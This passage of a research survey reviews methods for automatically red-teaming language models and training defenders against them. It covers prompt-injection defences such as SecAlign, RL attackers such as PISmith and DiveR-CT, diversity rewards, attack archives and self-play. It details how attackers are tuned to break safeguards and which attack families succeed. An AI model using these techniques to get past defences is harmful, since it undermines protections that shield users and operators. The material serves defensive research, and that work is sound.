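The fifth, sixth and eighth defenders also looked more robust than they were, because the attackers trained against them had relatively low win rates. Tseng and colleagues think those attackers got stuck during training, since the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, could beat all nine defenders. A developer who stopped at round eight could easily have taken the attacker's low win rate as evidence of a robust defense.

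People see the cyclic attacks as one trick, which a novice can easily learn to avoid. The attacks differ mainly in the size of the ring and the arrangement of stones inside it. KataGo's networks apparently learned to handle particular shapes, not the general idea of a ring. If two attacks belong to different families whenever a defense against one doesn't stop the other, the cyclic attacks make up many families. How well a defense generalizes therefore depends partly on how the defender represents the attacks, which may not match how people classify them.

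The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games once the nine-round defender searched more, and Wang and colleagues had already found that their attacker needed more computation to regain each percentage point of its win rate. Tseng and colleagues still think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. The obstacle is the computation needed to find those attacks, since in their experiments the attackers used 18 times as much as the defenders.

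*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar sequence in a program that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Adversarial training reduced successful attacks on the known weak spot by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A new attacker trained from scratch then found another weak spot.

### SecAlign's broader protection

The best-known evidence on the other side is *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), which trained language models on only two simple kinds of prompt injection. One places an instruction directly in the data, and the other adds a fake answer first, so that the original task appears finished. *SecAlign* then tested five models on these attacks and on more sophisticated ones, including three that optimize the injection automatically.

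Hand-written attacks never succeeded. Optimized attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, even though the models had not been trained on anything like them and the attacker had full access to each model. One optimized attack succeeded more than 50% of the time against StruQ, an earlier defense.

Chen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the training objective. Let $x$ be an input that contains an injection, $y_w$ the proper answer to the user's request, and $y_l$ the answer that obeys the injection. StruQ minimizes

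$$-\ln \pi(y_w\mid x)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an answer. This rewards the proper answer but doesn't mention the hijacked one. Suppose that training raises the probability of $y_w$ to 60%. The loss is the same whether the other 40% goes to harmless rewordings or to obeying the injection. An image classifier with few classes has less room for this problem, because raising the probability of the right class takes it away from the wrong ones.

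SecAlign instead uses direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Its loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the proper answer gains probability relative to the hijacked one. The model therefore learns directly that obeying text in the data is wrong, a lesson that doesn't depend on how the injection is worded.

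The result shows that narrow training data doesn't always produce a narrow defense. But the optimized attacks may have been a weaker test than they seemed. GCG, one of the three methods in SecAlign's test, is gradient-based, and in Hofer and colleagues' experiments a gradient-based attack succeeded about half as often as a language model that rewrote injections. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) confirms that SecAlign resists nearly all GCG injections, but it also breaks fine-tuned defenses of this kind with attacks that exploit the model's architecture. An adaptive search later broke SecAlign's successor, MetaSecAlign, in 96% of cases.

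The successor still provided real protection. When He and colleagues ran six adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 32.1% without a defense and 12.5% with MetaSecAlign. On InjecAgent, a benchmark with different tasks and tools, MetaSecAlign cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 55.4% to 4.2%. The protection therefore carried over to other attacks and settings, but it didn't hold up against the strongest search.

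### Changing what the defender checks

Changing the training target can also help when the attacks stay the same. In a repeat of their two-template experiment, He and colleagues changed only the safe demonstrations, adding reasoning that checks before each action whether it follows from the user's request.

| Defender (Qwen3-4B) | Clean tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks, five families | Success of adaptive search, 40 cases |
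|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 61.9% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the attacks | 49.5% | 19.6% | 40.0% |
| Fine-tuned with reasoning | 54.6% | 4.2% | 27.5% |

However an attacker rewords an injection, the user's request stays the same, so a model that compares its actions with that request has less need to recognize each new wording. Here the check reduced the success of the fixed attacks far more than fine-tuning alone had, and it restored some of the lost usefulness. The adaptive search still succeeded in 11 of 40 cases, so the check didn't fully make up for the narrow data.

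In another comparison, He and colleagues varied the training attacks. When they trained a defender with reinforcement learning on six kinds of simple hand-written attack, the adaptive search broke it in 20 of the 40 cases. This fell to 7 when they used attacks from an attacker rewarded for new strategies, and to 3 when they also added the reasoning check and separate rewards for security and usefulness. The drop from 20 to 7 is larger than chance would easily explain, but it may come partly from the attacks being stronger or more numerous, not just more varied.

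The reasoning check can also fail. In some of the remaining cases, the model correctly identified the injected instruction as untrusted but carried it out anyway. In others, it refused to use harmless information that the task required, such as a payment detail in a document. The security reward covered only the final outcome, so training didn't directly correct actions that contradicted the model's reasoning.

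Ma and colleagues doubt that training on more attacks is enough, and they place more trust in defenses that restrict the agent, such as CaMeL and ROPE. A developer can train a detector on every injection their attacker finds, but the attacker can then repeat the search against each retrained detector. Results from He and colleagues suggest that training can at least slow the search. Among the adaptive attacks that succeeded on Qwen3-4B, the median number of rounds was 19 against their defense and 11 against MetaSecAlign, although what counts as a round differs between attacks.

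## Rewards and search methods that keep an attacker varied

He and colleagues got their strongest defender by training it on attacks from an attacker that earned extra reward for new strategies. Developers have tried many versions of this idea. In the simplest, they add a variety term $V$ to the reward for success:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[R(x)+b\,V(x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an attack, and $b$ is the weight given to variety. The attacker will raise $V$ in the easiest way it finds, so if a synonym raises $V$ as much as a new technique does, it will learn to use synonyms. The definition of $V$ therefore matters a great deal. Other methods keep the reward unchanged and vary the attacker's assignments, or replace reward maximization with another kind of search.

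### Entropy bonuses

Token entropy is the least specific reward because it measures only how hard the attacker's next word is to predict. PISmith, the prompt injection attacker, relies on it to get past defenses that block almost every early attempt.

Yin and colleagues first drop the usual penalty for straying from the reference model $\pi_0$. They point out that the penalty has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=-H(\pi)+H(\pi,\pi_0)$$

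Lowering the first part keeps the attacker's choices uncertain, which helps it find a working attack by chance. The second part, the cross-entropy, grows when the attacker writes text that the reference model would rarely write. An ordinary chat model rarely writes effective injections, so this part penalizes the attacker for writing them. Perez and colleagues had used the same penalty to keep their attacker varied. Both views can be right because the penalty preserves whatever variety the reference model already has, while PISmith needs attacks that this model hardly ever produces.

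A plain entropy bonus has its own problem. Early in training there are so few successes that the bonus outweighs them, and the attacker drifts into incoherent text. PISmith therefore pays the bonus only while entropy is below 0.5, and ties its weight to the average reward $\bar r$:

$$\beta(\bar r)=0.001+0.009\cdot\frac{\max(0.5-\bar r,\;0)}{0.5}$$

The weight is 0.01 when no attacks work, 0.0055 when a quarter work, and 0.001 once half do, so the attacker explores most when its attacks are failing.

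PISmith also gives rare successes more influence. In a group of 15 attacks with one success, standard GRPO scores the success at about 3.7 and each failure at about −0.27, so the 14 failures together weigh as much as the success. PISmith multiplies the success's score by up to 5, and by about 4.5 in this case. The table shows the success rate per attempt against the 8-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, averaged over 13 benchmarks.

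| Attacker | Success per attempt |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, with the penalty | 5% |
| Extra weight on successes only | 9% |
| Entropy bonus only | 57% |
| Both | 87% |

The second and last rows give the best test of the bonus, because the first row also keeps the penalty. In that comparison, adding the bonus turned an attacker that hardly worked into one that broke essentially every case within ten attempts.

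The bonus probably didn't make the attacker use more techniques. On these benchmarks, the attacker's instructions already prescribed one pretext for every injection, so any variety the bonus preserved was mostly in how the attacker carried out that pretext. This is the wording term in the earlier split of entropy into family and wording. Yin and colleagues measured attack success and the usefulness of the defended models, neither of which shows how many techniques the attacker used. The PIPETTE researchers later found PISmith reusing the same trick from task to task. An attacker can satisfy an entropy bonus while staying within one family of techniques, as the thriller plots of Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers also showed.

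### Novelty in wording and meaning

Curiosity-driven red teaming, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, rewards an attack for being unlike the attacker's earlier ones. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, set out its reward, which in simplified form is

$$R_{\text{success}}+\beta_1 V_{\text{entropy}}+\beta_2 V_{\text{wording}}+\beta_3 V_{\text{meaning}}-\beta_4\,\text{gibberish}$$

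along with the penalty for leaving the reference model. $V_{\text{wording}}$ is high when an attack shares few word sequences with earlier ones, and $V_{\text{meaning}}$ is high when its embedding is far from theirs on average. The last term is there because random text is a cheap way to be new.

The average distance stops working as the history grows. Suppose the history holds 1,000 attacks and the attacker finds an outlier whose cosine similarity to all of them is 0. If it then writes ten copies of that outlier, the average similarity of the next copy to the history is $10/1010$, or about 0.01. After 100 copies, it is only about 0.09. The attacker can therefore repeat itself for a long time and keep nearly the full reward for novelty.

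Zhao and colleagues compare each attack only with its $k$ nearest neighbors in the history:

$$V_{\text{meaning}}(x)=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x'\in N_k(x)}\cos(v_x,v_{x'})$$

With $k=10$, ten copies of the outlier bring the average similarity to 1, and a further copy earns the lowest possible score.

DiveR-CT also changes how success is rewarded, requiring only that the average classifier score reach a threshold and maximizing variety among the attackers that meet it. A classifier might score one unsafe answer 0.96 and another 0.83, but a developer collecting attacks wants both. A multiplier on the success term rises when the average is below the threshold and falls when the average is above it. In the earlier example, fictional framing scored 0.9, translation 0.8 and claims of authority 0.3, and an attacker that maximized success used only fictional framing. If the required average were 0.65, an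 equal mixture of the three would meet it with 0.67, and the attacker would gain nothing by dropping the weaker families.

Zhao and colleagues report that DiveR-CT produced more varied attacks than the curiosity method at a range of success rates, and was less prone to exploiting flaws in the classifier. Against Llama models with stronger safety training, the curiosity method's fixed weights made its success rate drop steeply.

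The remaining weakness is the embedding, which Song and colleagues found depends far more on the harmful request than on the strategy. An attacker that can choose its subject can therefore earn much more novelty from a new topic than from a new technique. A collection of attacks that covers more topics may be well worth having, but all of them could still use the same technique.

An attacker can find other shortcuts when the harmful request is fixed. Wen and colleagues' RL-Hammer (2025) uses GRPO to train an attacker against an undefended and a defended model at once, so that it has some successes to learn from. Damianakis and Psounis note that when Wen and colleagues also rewarded diversity, the attacker made the surface edits described earlier. These edits change the tokens and shift the embedding but leave the technique the same. When Yin and colleagues trained RL-Hammer on the same 100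 examples as PISmith, it succeeded 48% of the time per attempt and 70% of the time within ten attempts.

### Varied goals, then varied styles

A developer can also build in variety before training starts. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write thousands of different goals for the attacker, each with its own yes-or-no question for judging success. They did this partly because no single classifier can determine whether a prompt injection has worked, since the same answer may be correct for one user and the result of a hijack for another.

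With varied goals alone, the attacks still followed a few patterns, such as asking for a satirical opinion piece on whatever the subject was. So the researchers let the attacker make several attempts at each goal and rewarded the later ones for differing in style from those before. To isolate style, they computed the directions in embedding space that the goals occupy and removed them from every attack. The reward for the latest attack $x_T$ was then

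$$V_{\text{style}}=1-\max_{t<T}\cos\big(v^{\text{style}}_{t},\,v^{\text{style}}_{T}\big)$$

In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate represents the goal and the second represents the style. The attacks $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and $(-0.8,\,0.6)$ have a cosine of −0.28, so they look very different, and an attacker could earn the reward just by moving away from its goal. Removing the first coordinate makes the attacks identical, so the reward is zero.

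The full reward multiplied this term by the scores for success and brevity. The first attempt at a goal instead used a score for similarity to an example attack in place of this term. Because the scores were multiplied, a novel attack that failed earned almost nothing, as did a successful copy. The brevity score was necessary because the attacker could otherwise add arbitrary text to look more varied.

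The table shows results for jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over ten attempts per goal and three training runs. Higher diversity scores mean more varied attacks.

| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded for success | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity-driven | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Varied goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
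| Varied goals, reward for any difference | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Varied goals, reward for difference in style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The most varied trained attacker had a success rate per attempt 17 percentage points lower than the one that collapsed. But both kinds of attacker succeeded at every goal at least once in ten attempts. For a developer looking for weaknesses, the share of goals reached at least once matters more than the average success rate.

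The curiosity-driven attacker did worse than its scores suggest. When Beutel and colleagues read its attacks, they found them fairly uniform, and the attacker's success rate varied enormously between runs.

Beutel and colleagues' own attackers also exploited a flaw in how success was scored. For jailbreaks, the score was the average of two judgments, one from the question about the specific goal and one from a general classifier of unsafe content. An attacker could get half the score by eliciting any unsafe answer. Judged only by the specific question, the attacker with varied goals and no style reward succeeded 15% of the time, and the versions that made several attempts succeeded 3% of the time. The attackers mostly did not pursue their assigned goals, so the attacks did not reflect much of the variety in those goals. Beutel and colleagues note that one could multiply the two judgments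 instead, though they did not report trying it.

The prompt injection experiments used the specific question as the only judge, and this problem did not arise. The three trained versions succeeded 32% to 42% of the time, compared with 2% for prompting alone. Style diversity was 0.56 with varied goals alone and 0.62 with the style reward, but it varied between runs by more than this difference.

The style reward also doesn't discourage repetition across goals, because it compares an attack only with earlier attempts at the same goal. Each goal had five attempts in training, so an attacker could learn five styles, use them in turn for every goal and collect the reward each time.

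More recent attackers also start from generated assignments. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) give a language model a one-line description of something a target should not do, such as writing malware. The model returns specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a rubric for judging the answer. Combining these gave 36,220 training prompts for an 8-billion-parameter attacker. The attacker's reward has three levels: one for output without a readable attack, one for an attack that fails and one for an attack that works.

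The trained attacker succeeded more often than the untrained one, even on kinds of misbehavior left out of training, where separate detection programs judged success. Training on varied goals seems to teach skills that carry over to new ones. But the rubric checks only the target's answer, not whether the attacker used its assigned disguise. An attacker trained this way could end up using one disguise for every goal, much as Beutel and colleagues' attackers settled for any unsafe answer.

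PISmith also improved with more varied training cases. Training on 300 examples from three datasets instead of 100 from one raised its per-attempt success rate against MetaSecAlign from 87% to 99%. The gain was larger against GPT-5-nano in AgentDojo, where adding tasks from a second agent benchmark raised success from 24% to 52%. Yin and colleagues credit the broader coverage, but the more varied training sets were also larger.

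### Rewards for new techniques

According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that earns reward for fundamentally different manipulation techniques, not for new wordings. PIPETTE similarly rewards its attacker for new techniques, while the other methods only approximate this kind of reward.

Such a reward depends on how well a program decides what counts as new. If the program classifies superficial changes as new techniques, the attacker will produce superficial changes. Damianakis and Psounis say that Google has published neither its list of strategies nor figures for how many of them its attacker covers, so outsiders can't check how well the classification works.

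Google published a comparison that shows how much a broad search can miss. Against a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash survived in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker was limited to one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation, the model survived in only 36%. So at least 24% of the scenarios fell to the restricted attacker but not to the general one.

The general attacker may have settled on other techniques and rarely tried this one, or it may have tried many techniques and spent too few attempts on each. The figures fit both explanations. A reward for new techniques helps in the first case but could make the second worse, because it rewards the attacker for moving on from a technique before it has learned to use it well.

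A library of named strategies doesn't guarantee that an attacker will use them all either. PIMiner, a recent attacker, gathers strategies and shows examples of them to a language model. It has seven strategies, but Damianakis and Psounis report that two of them supply about 80% of the examples.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Some methods give up maximization altogether. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is a model trained to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. Lee and colleagues applied the idea to attackers in 2024. If training succeeds, the probability of attack $x$ is

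$$\pi(x)=\frac{R(x)}{\sum_{x'}R(x')}$$

If we treat each of the three families from before as a single attack, fiction, with a reward of 0.9, gets 45% of the samples, translation 40% and claims of authority 15%. The average reward is 0.77, lower than the 0.90 for an attacker that uses only fiction. But the weakest family appears about once in seven attacks, compared with once in 185,000 for the reward maximizer with a weak penalty.

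A developer who wants more success can raise every reward to a power before training. At a power of 10, the shares become about 76%, 24% and 0.001%, so the attacker collapses again. Much like the penalty weight $\beta$ in reinforcement learning, the power determines how much small differences in reward matter.

Proportional sampling also treats every wording as a separate output, so even a correct sampler draws more samples from a family with more wordings that work.

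Zhao and colleagues, who propose a rival method, also object that an attacker can only sample in proportion to rewards it has found, and nothing in this objective makes it search for new ones. Lee and colleagues' attacker started from 3,003 manually collected toxic prompts, so it needed a varied set of attacks before it could learn to produce varied attacks itself. The objection seems fair. The method usefully keeps an attacker from abandoning families of attacks it already knows, but it does much less to find new ones.

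### Archives of attacks

Quality-diversity search keeps a table with one cell for each kind of attack and tries to fill every cell with the best example it can find. *Rainbow Teaming*, by Samvelyan and colleagues, brought it to language models in 2024 with a table whose axes were the category of harm and the style of attack. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* followed in 2025.

Suppose that the archive has two kinds of harm and three styles, and that each cell records how often its stored attack works.

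| | Fiction | Translation | Authority claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.9 | 0.4 | empty |
| Malware | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

At each step, the program picks a stored attack, has a language model rewrite it for a given cell, tests the result, and keeps it only if it beats the attack already stored in that cell.

1. It rewrites the fraud attack that uses fiction as a malware attack that uses translation. The new attack works 50% of the time, so it replaces the old one at 0.2.
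2. It writes another fraud attack with fiction, which works 80% of the time. The cell already holds one at 0.9, so the program discards the new attack.
3. It writes a fraud attack that claims authority. This works only 10% of the time, but the cell was empty, so the attack stays.

Rewarding the attacker only for success would have favored the second of these attacks over both of the others. The archive compares attacks only within a cell, so a strong family of attacks can't displace a weak one, and it keeps at most one of a thousand paraphrases of the same attack. If the developer then trains the defender to block fiction attacks, the archive still contains translation attacks at 0.5 and 0.4 for the attacker to build on, while a collapsed attacker would have to rediscover translation.

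The drawback is that someone has to choose the archive's axes, and a technique they don't cover gets no cell of its own. Zhao and colleagues object that *Rainbow Teaming* depends on features designed by experts, carefully written instructions for the models that rewrite and judge attacks, and human-written attacks to start from. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker can be deemed successful for fooling the judge instead of the target. In an archive, this error persists because a worthless attack with a perfect score stays in its cell and keeps out real ones.

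AutoPI, Damianakis and Psounis's attacker, similarly works through a published list of 132 fine-grained techniques. Against Qwen3.6-35B, 54 of the 132 never appeared in a successful injection. The model may still be vulnerable to some of these, because the sweep stops at the first success in each scenario and some techniques may have come too late in the order to be tried. Three broader techniques that never worked for AutoPI also worked for one of the rival attackers, so a technique's failure may reflect a weakness in AutoPI rather than a strong defender.

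### What each kind of variety buys

The methods solve different problems. An entropy bonus helps an attacker find its first successes, and PISmith's results are strong evidence for this. Rewarding novelty in meaning mainly widens the range of subjects, and giving the attacker varied goals does so more directly, provided that it has to pursue them. Robustness estimates are inflated when the test is missing families of attack that still work, and only rewards and archives organized by technique address that problem.

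That last kind of variety usually comes with a somewhat lower success rate. Damianakis and Psounis summarize results from *ASPIRE* (2026), a red-teaming system for agents, which compared a search that only refined what worked with one that only explored. The refining search succeeded more often, 45.5% against 40.0%, but found only 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the exploring search found 81. A developer who looked only at success rates would therefore have chosen the search that found less than a third as many. *ASPIRE* counts each combination of consequence, method and environment as one vulnerability, so the 81 are not 81 different techniques.

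Many of these methods have not yet been tested to see whether the extra variety makes a better defender. Beutel and colleagues scored their attackers only on success and diversity. Yin and colleagues mention defense as a possible use of PISmith but evaluated it as an attacker. Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on AutoPI's injections.

Zhao and colleagues did take that step. They fine-tuned models on the attacks they had collected and report that DiveR-CT's more varied attacks produced safer models than the comparison methods' attacks did. This is direct evidence that variety helps. But the attacks varied in wording and meaning, so the benefit could have come from broader coverage of harmful subjects just as well as from new techniques. Lee and colleagues also intended their attacks for safety tuning.

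Other researchers have trained defenders on attacks from PISmith and RL-Hammer, and He and colleagues trained defenders against an attacker rewarded for new strategies, but neither experiment isolated the effect of attack variety. For a cleaner comparison, Damianakis and Psounis propose training defenders on attacks from different attackers with the same training budget, then testing them with adaptive attacks kept out of training.

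## Training against many or changing opponents

A developer can also change the attacker's opponent instead of its reward. Once the defender has learned to block a technique, that technique earns no reward, and training pushes the attacker toward another. A small game shows when this produces a robust defender and when the two sides only keep adapting to each other.

### A game with three attack families

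Suppose there are three attack families, A, B and C, and the defender can block only one at a time. An attack succeeds unless the defender blocks its family. Each side responds only to the other's latest move. The attacker uses A, so the developer trains the defender to block A, and a retest with A shows 0% success. A new attacker then learns to use B and succeeds 100% of the time. The developer trains the defender to block B, the defender stops blocking A, and a retest with B shows 0% success. This cycle can continue forever, with every retest showing 0% success and every new attacker succeeding 100% of the time.

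A fairer measure of the defense is the attacker's success rate at equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. If the defender chooses its block uniformly at random, each attack family succeeds two thirds of the time, so the attacker can't do better than that. If the attacker chooses its family uniformly at random, any block stops one third of the attacks, so the defender can't push the rate any lower. The equilibrium success rate is therefore about 67%.

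Now suppose the developer keeps every past attack and tests on all of them. After three rounds the collection contains A, B and C in equal numbers, so the measured attack success rate is 67% whichever family the defender blocks. Keeping the old attacks corrects the estimate, but the defender can still block only one family. If it could block $m$ families out of $n$, the equilibrium value would be $1-m/n$.

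| Families the defender can block | Success if it picks them at random | Success against a fixed choice, once the attacker finds a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |

The last column is closer to ordinary deployment, where a developer releases one model and attackers can study it. Random choice also helps less if the attacker can try again. Even if the defender with one block chooses it at random again before each attempt, an attacker succeeds at least once in three attempts 96% of the time.

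Memory therefore removes the problem only if the defender can block all three families at once. That capacity isn't enough without memory, because the defender will still cycle if training on the newest attacks overwrites what it learned about older ones. A language model can always block every attack by refusing every request, so the practical limit is how much it can block while staying useful. There may also be many more than three families. The Go defender trained for nine rounds could beat every earlier attacker, given enough search, but still lost to a newly trained one.

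### Fictitious play, double oracle and PSRO

Game theorists have several algorithms for escaping such cycles. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each side responds to all of the other's past moves. In each round, the attacker uses the family that the defender has blocked least often, and the defender blocks the family that the attacker has used most often.

Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the long-run frequencies approach an equilibrium in any two-player game with finitely many moves where one side's gain is the other's loss. Here they approach one third for each family. The proof applies only to these frequencies. The newest defender still blocks a single family, so a developer who deploys it alone doesn't get the equilibrium mix.

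The double oracle algorithm, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum introduced in 2003, keeps a short list of moves for each side and finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to those lists. An "oracle" for each side then searches all possible moves for the best answer to the opponent's current mix of moves. If that answer improves on the current result, it joins that side's list. The algorithm stops when neither oracle finds an improvement.

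| Attacks on the list | Blocks on the list | Success at the restricted equilibrium | Improvement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0% | Attack with B |
| A, B | A | 100% | Block B |
| A, B | A, B | 50% | Attack with C |
| A, B, C | A, B | 100% | Block C |
| A, B, C | A, B, C | 67% | None |

In the third row, the defense looks better than it can ever be, because C isn't on the list yet. The algorithm moves beyond this row only if the attacker's oracle finds C.

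Nobody can search every possible attack on a language model, or every strategy in a complex video game. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues published in 2017, replace the exact oracles with reinforcement learning:

1. Start with one attacker and one defender.
2. Play every attacker against every defender and record the success rates in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture of attackers and a mixture of defenders.
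4. Train a new attacker against the mixture of defenders, and a new defender against the mixture of attackers.
5. Add both to the table and repeat.

The rule in step 3 determines the algorithm. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives the endless cycle. Equal weights give a version of fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give a version of double oracle.

PSRO is only as good as its learned oracles. If the attacker has collapsed onto A and B and training never uncovers C, PSRO settles at the third row and its table shows a 50% equilibrium. Keeping old opponents preserves the techniques that attackers have already found, but it doesn't uncover the rest.

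### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues described in 2019, is the best-known large system of this kind. It plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which one style of play may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Training against only the newest opponent can therefore cycle through the same styles without overall improvement.

AlphaStar trained in a league of current and past players. The main agents, which DeepMind wanted to end up with, played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The remaining 15% went to past players that they could no longer beat and to past exploiters. Among the past players, harder opponents came up more often. If $w_i$ is the agent's win rate against opponent $i$, the chance of meeting that opponent is proportional to

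$$(1-w_i)^p$$

where a larger $p$ concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. With $p=2$ and win rates of 90%, 50% and 10% against three opponents, the agent would meet them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of these games.

The league also contained exploiters, which didn't need to play well in general. Some looked only for weaknesses in the current main agents, and others looked for weaknesses in the whole league. Each time an exploiter of the main agents finished, the league stored a frozen copy and restarted the exploiter from a model trained on human games, so the next search didn't begin from the last exploit.

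AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Its training took a lot of computation. Twelve agents learned at once for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialized chips, and there were about 900 stored players by the end.

### Populations of attackers, defenders and past versions

A population of attackers gives the defender several kinds of attack to learn from at once. Eugene Vinitsky, Yuqing Du and colleagues tested this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020). They trained controllers for simulated robots while an adversary disturbed the robots' movements. A controller trained against one adversary was often easy for a new adversary to exploit. When they started several adversaries from different random parameters and drew one at random for each episode, the controller became more robust and coped better with changes to the simulated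 physics that it had not encountered in training.

If a population of five attackers evenly splits a fixed number of training episodes, each gets only a fifth of the experience a single attacker would get. All five may also end up using the same technique, because nothing requires them to differ.

The developer can instead train the attacker against a population of defenders. An attack that works on one defender may fail on the next, so training rewards the attacker for learning more than one technique. The developer has to run all these defenders, and their weaknesses have to differ. If fictional framing is the best attack against all of them, an attacker rewarded for success will still use only that.

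Training against past versions of an opponent protects against forgetting, much as replaying old samples does for a GAN's discriminator, but it can't expose the defender to a technique that no earlier attacker found. Past versions take little storage, but training against them leaves less time for the current opponent. PSRO's table also grows with the square of the population. With 20 attackers and 20 defenders it has 400 pairings, and adding one of each requires 41 more.

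### Active Attacks

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) combines a changing defender with a store of old attacks. It trains a GFlowNet attacker, which samples attacks in proportion to their reward. At regular intervals, the method fine-tunes the target model to refuse the attacks collected so far, so those attacks no longer earn reward. It then resets the attacker to its original parameters, clears its training buffer, and restarts the search. The method separately stores successful attacks from every round and trains a final attacker on all of them.

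To compare methods, they fine-tuned a target model on 1,024 attacks from each one, then tested the fine-tuned model against attacks from all the methods. The table shows averages over four target models.

| Source of the training attacks | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 39.6% |
| Reward for success only | 81.5% |
| Reward for success and novelty | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 99.7% |

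They also tested the last two methods against each other. Attacks from the new method succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained on ordinary GFlowNet attacks, while ordinary GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained on the new method's attacks. The paper's abstract presents this as an improvement "from 0.07% to 31.28%", but the two figures are for different attackers and different defenders.

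The extra retraining added only 1 hour and 18 minutes (5.76%) to a run of 22 hours and 34 minutes. Training on attacks collected from one small model also protected nine other models, some much larger, which then resisted 97.5% to 99.4% of attacks.

The method demonstrably broadens the range of harmful subjects that attacks cover. Yun and colleagues noticed that attacks could have distant embeddings and still belong to one category of harm, so they measured how widely attacks spread over categories such as privacy, hate and violent crime. This spread rose with each round until it leveled off after five. In their examples, the ordinary GFlowNet generates three requests for someone's home address, whereas the new attacker also generates questions about violence and racial dislike. These are plain questions on different subjects, so the measure can't show whether the attacker learned more techniques.

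The near-perfect score was also measured against attackers that apparently never trained against the finished defender. In the three-family game, this would be like testing a patched defender on past attacks, except that the collection here includes every round. The final fine-tuning used only refusals, and although scores on the six general benchmarks stayed roughly level, those benchmarks don't measure whether the model refuses harmless requests.

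### Self-RedTeam and AdvGame

Active Attacks retrains the defender only occasionally. Self-RedTeam, the self-play system from Liu and colleagues, uses a single model as both attacker and defender and updates both roles continuously. Its attacks were more varied than those of an attacker trained alone.

A changing defender was not enough to produce that variety, however. Both roles in Self-RedTeam reason privately before they write. When Liu and colleagues removed this reasoning, self-play produced the least varied attacks of any version, below even the attacker that faced a fixed defender. The link between varied attacks and a robust defender was mixed at best. For Qwen2.5-14B with no extra training on ordinary conversations, removing the reasoning lowered the failure rate on HarmBench's adversarial prompts from 4.6% to 3.1% but raised it on the DAN jailbreaks from 4.0% to 8.2%.

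Self-RedTeam comes with a theoretical guarantee. If a refusal earns zero reward and training reaches an equilibrium, then for every prompt $x$ the defender's expected reward satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\ge 0$$

where $\pi_D^*$ is the equilibrium defender and $r$ is negative for harmful answers. The defender could refuse everything and earn zero, so the equilibrium value can't be negative. If some prompt gave less than that value, the attacker would switch to it.

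The proof assumes the defender can choose a suitable response to each prompt separately, which amounts to being able to block all three families in the small game. *MAGIC* (2026), a related method, adds that the guarantee holds only on average. A defender that earns +1 nine times out of ten and −1 the tenth time averages 0.8, yet one in ten of its responses is harmful. It is also unknown whether training reaches the equilibrium. X-Teaming, an attack spread over several messages, still succeeded 62–80% of the time against three models trained with Self-RedTeam, down from 76–88%.

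Generating fresh attacks made self-play take 44% to 48% longer than training a defender on a fixed set. With the extra training on ordinary conversations, the total times were about equal.

AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that sharing parameters can mix up the two models' goals and reduce the variety of attacks. They also reject a zero-sum game, because the attacker could win it by making the defender write gibberish. Their attacker instead earns reward when the defender answers a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

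The table gives success rates on HarmBench's requests for attacks on Qwen2.5-7B. AdvGame's attacker had ten tries per request.

| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

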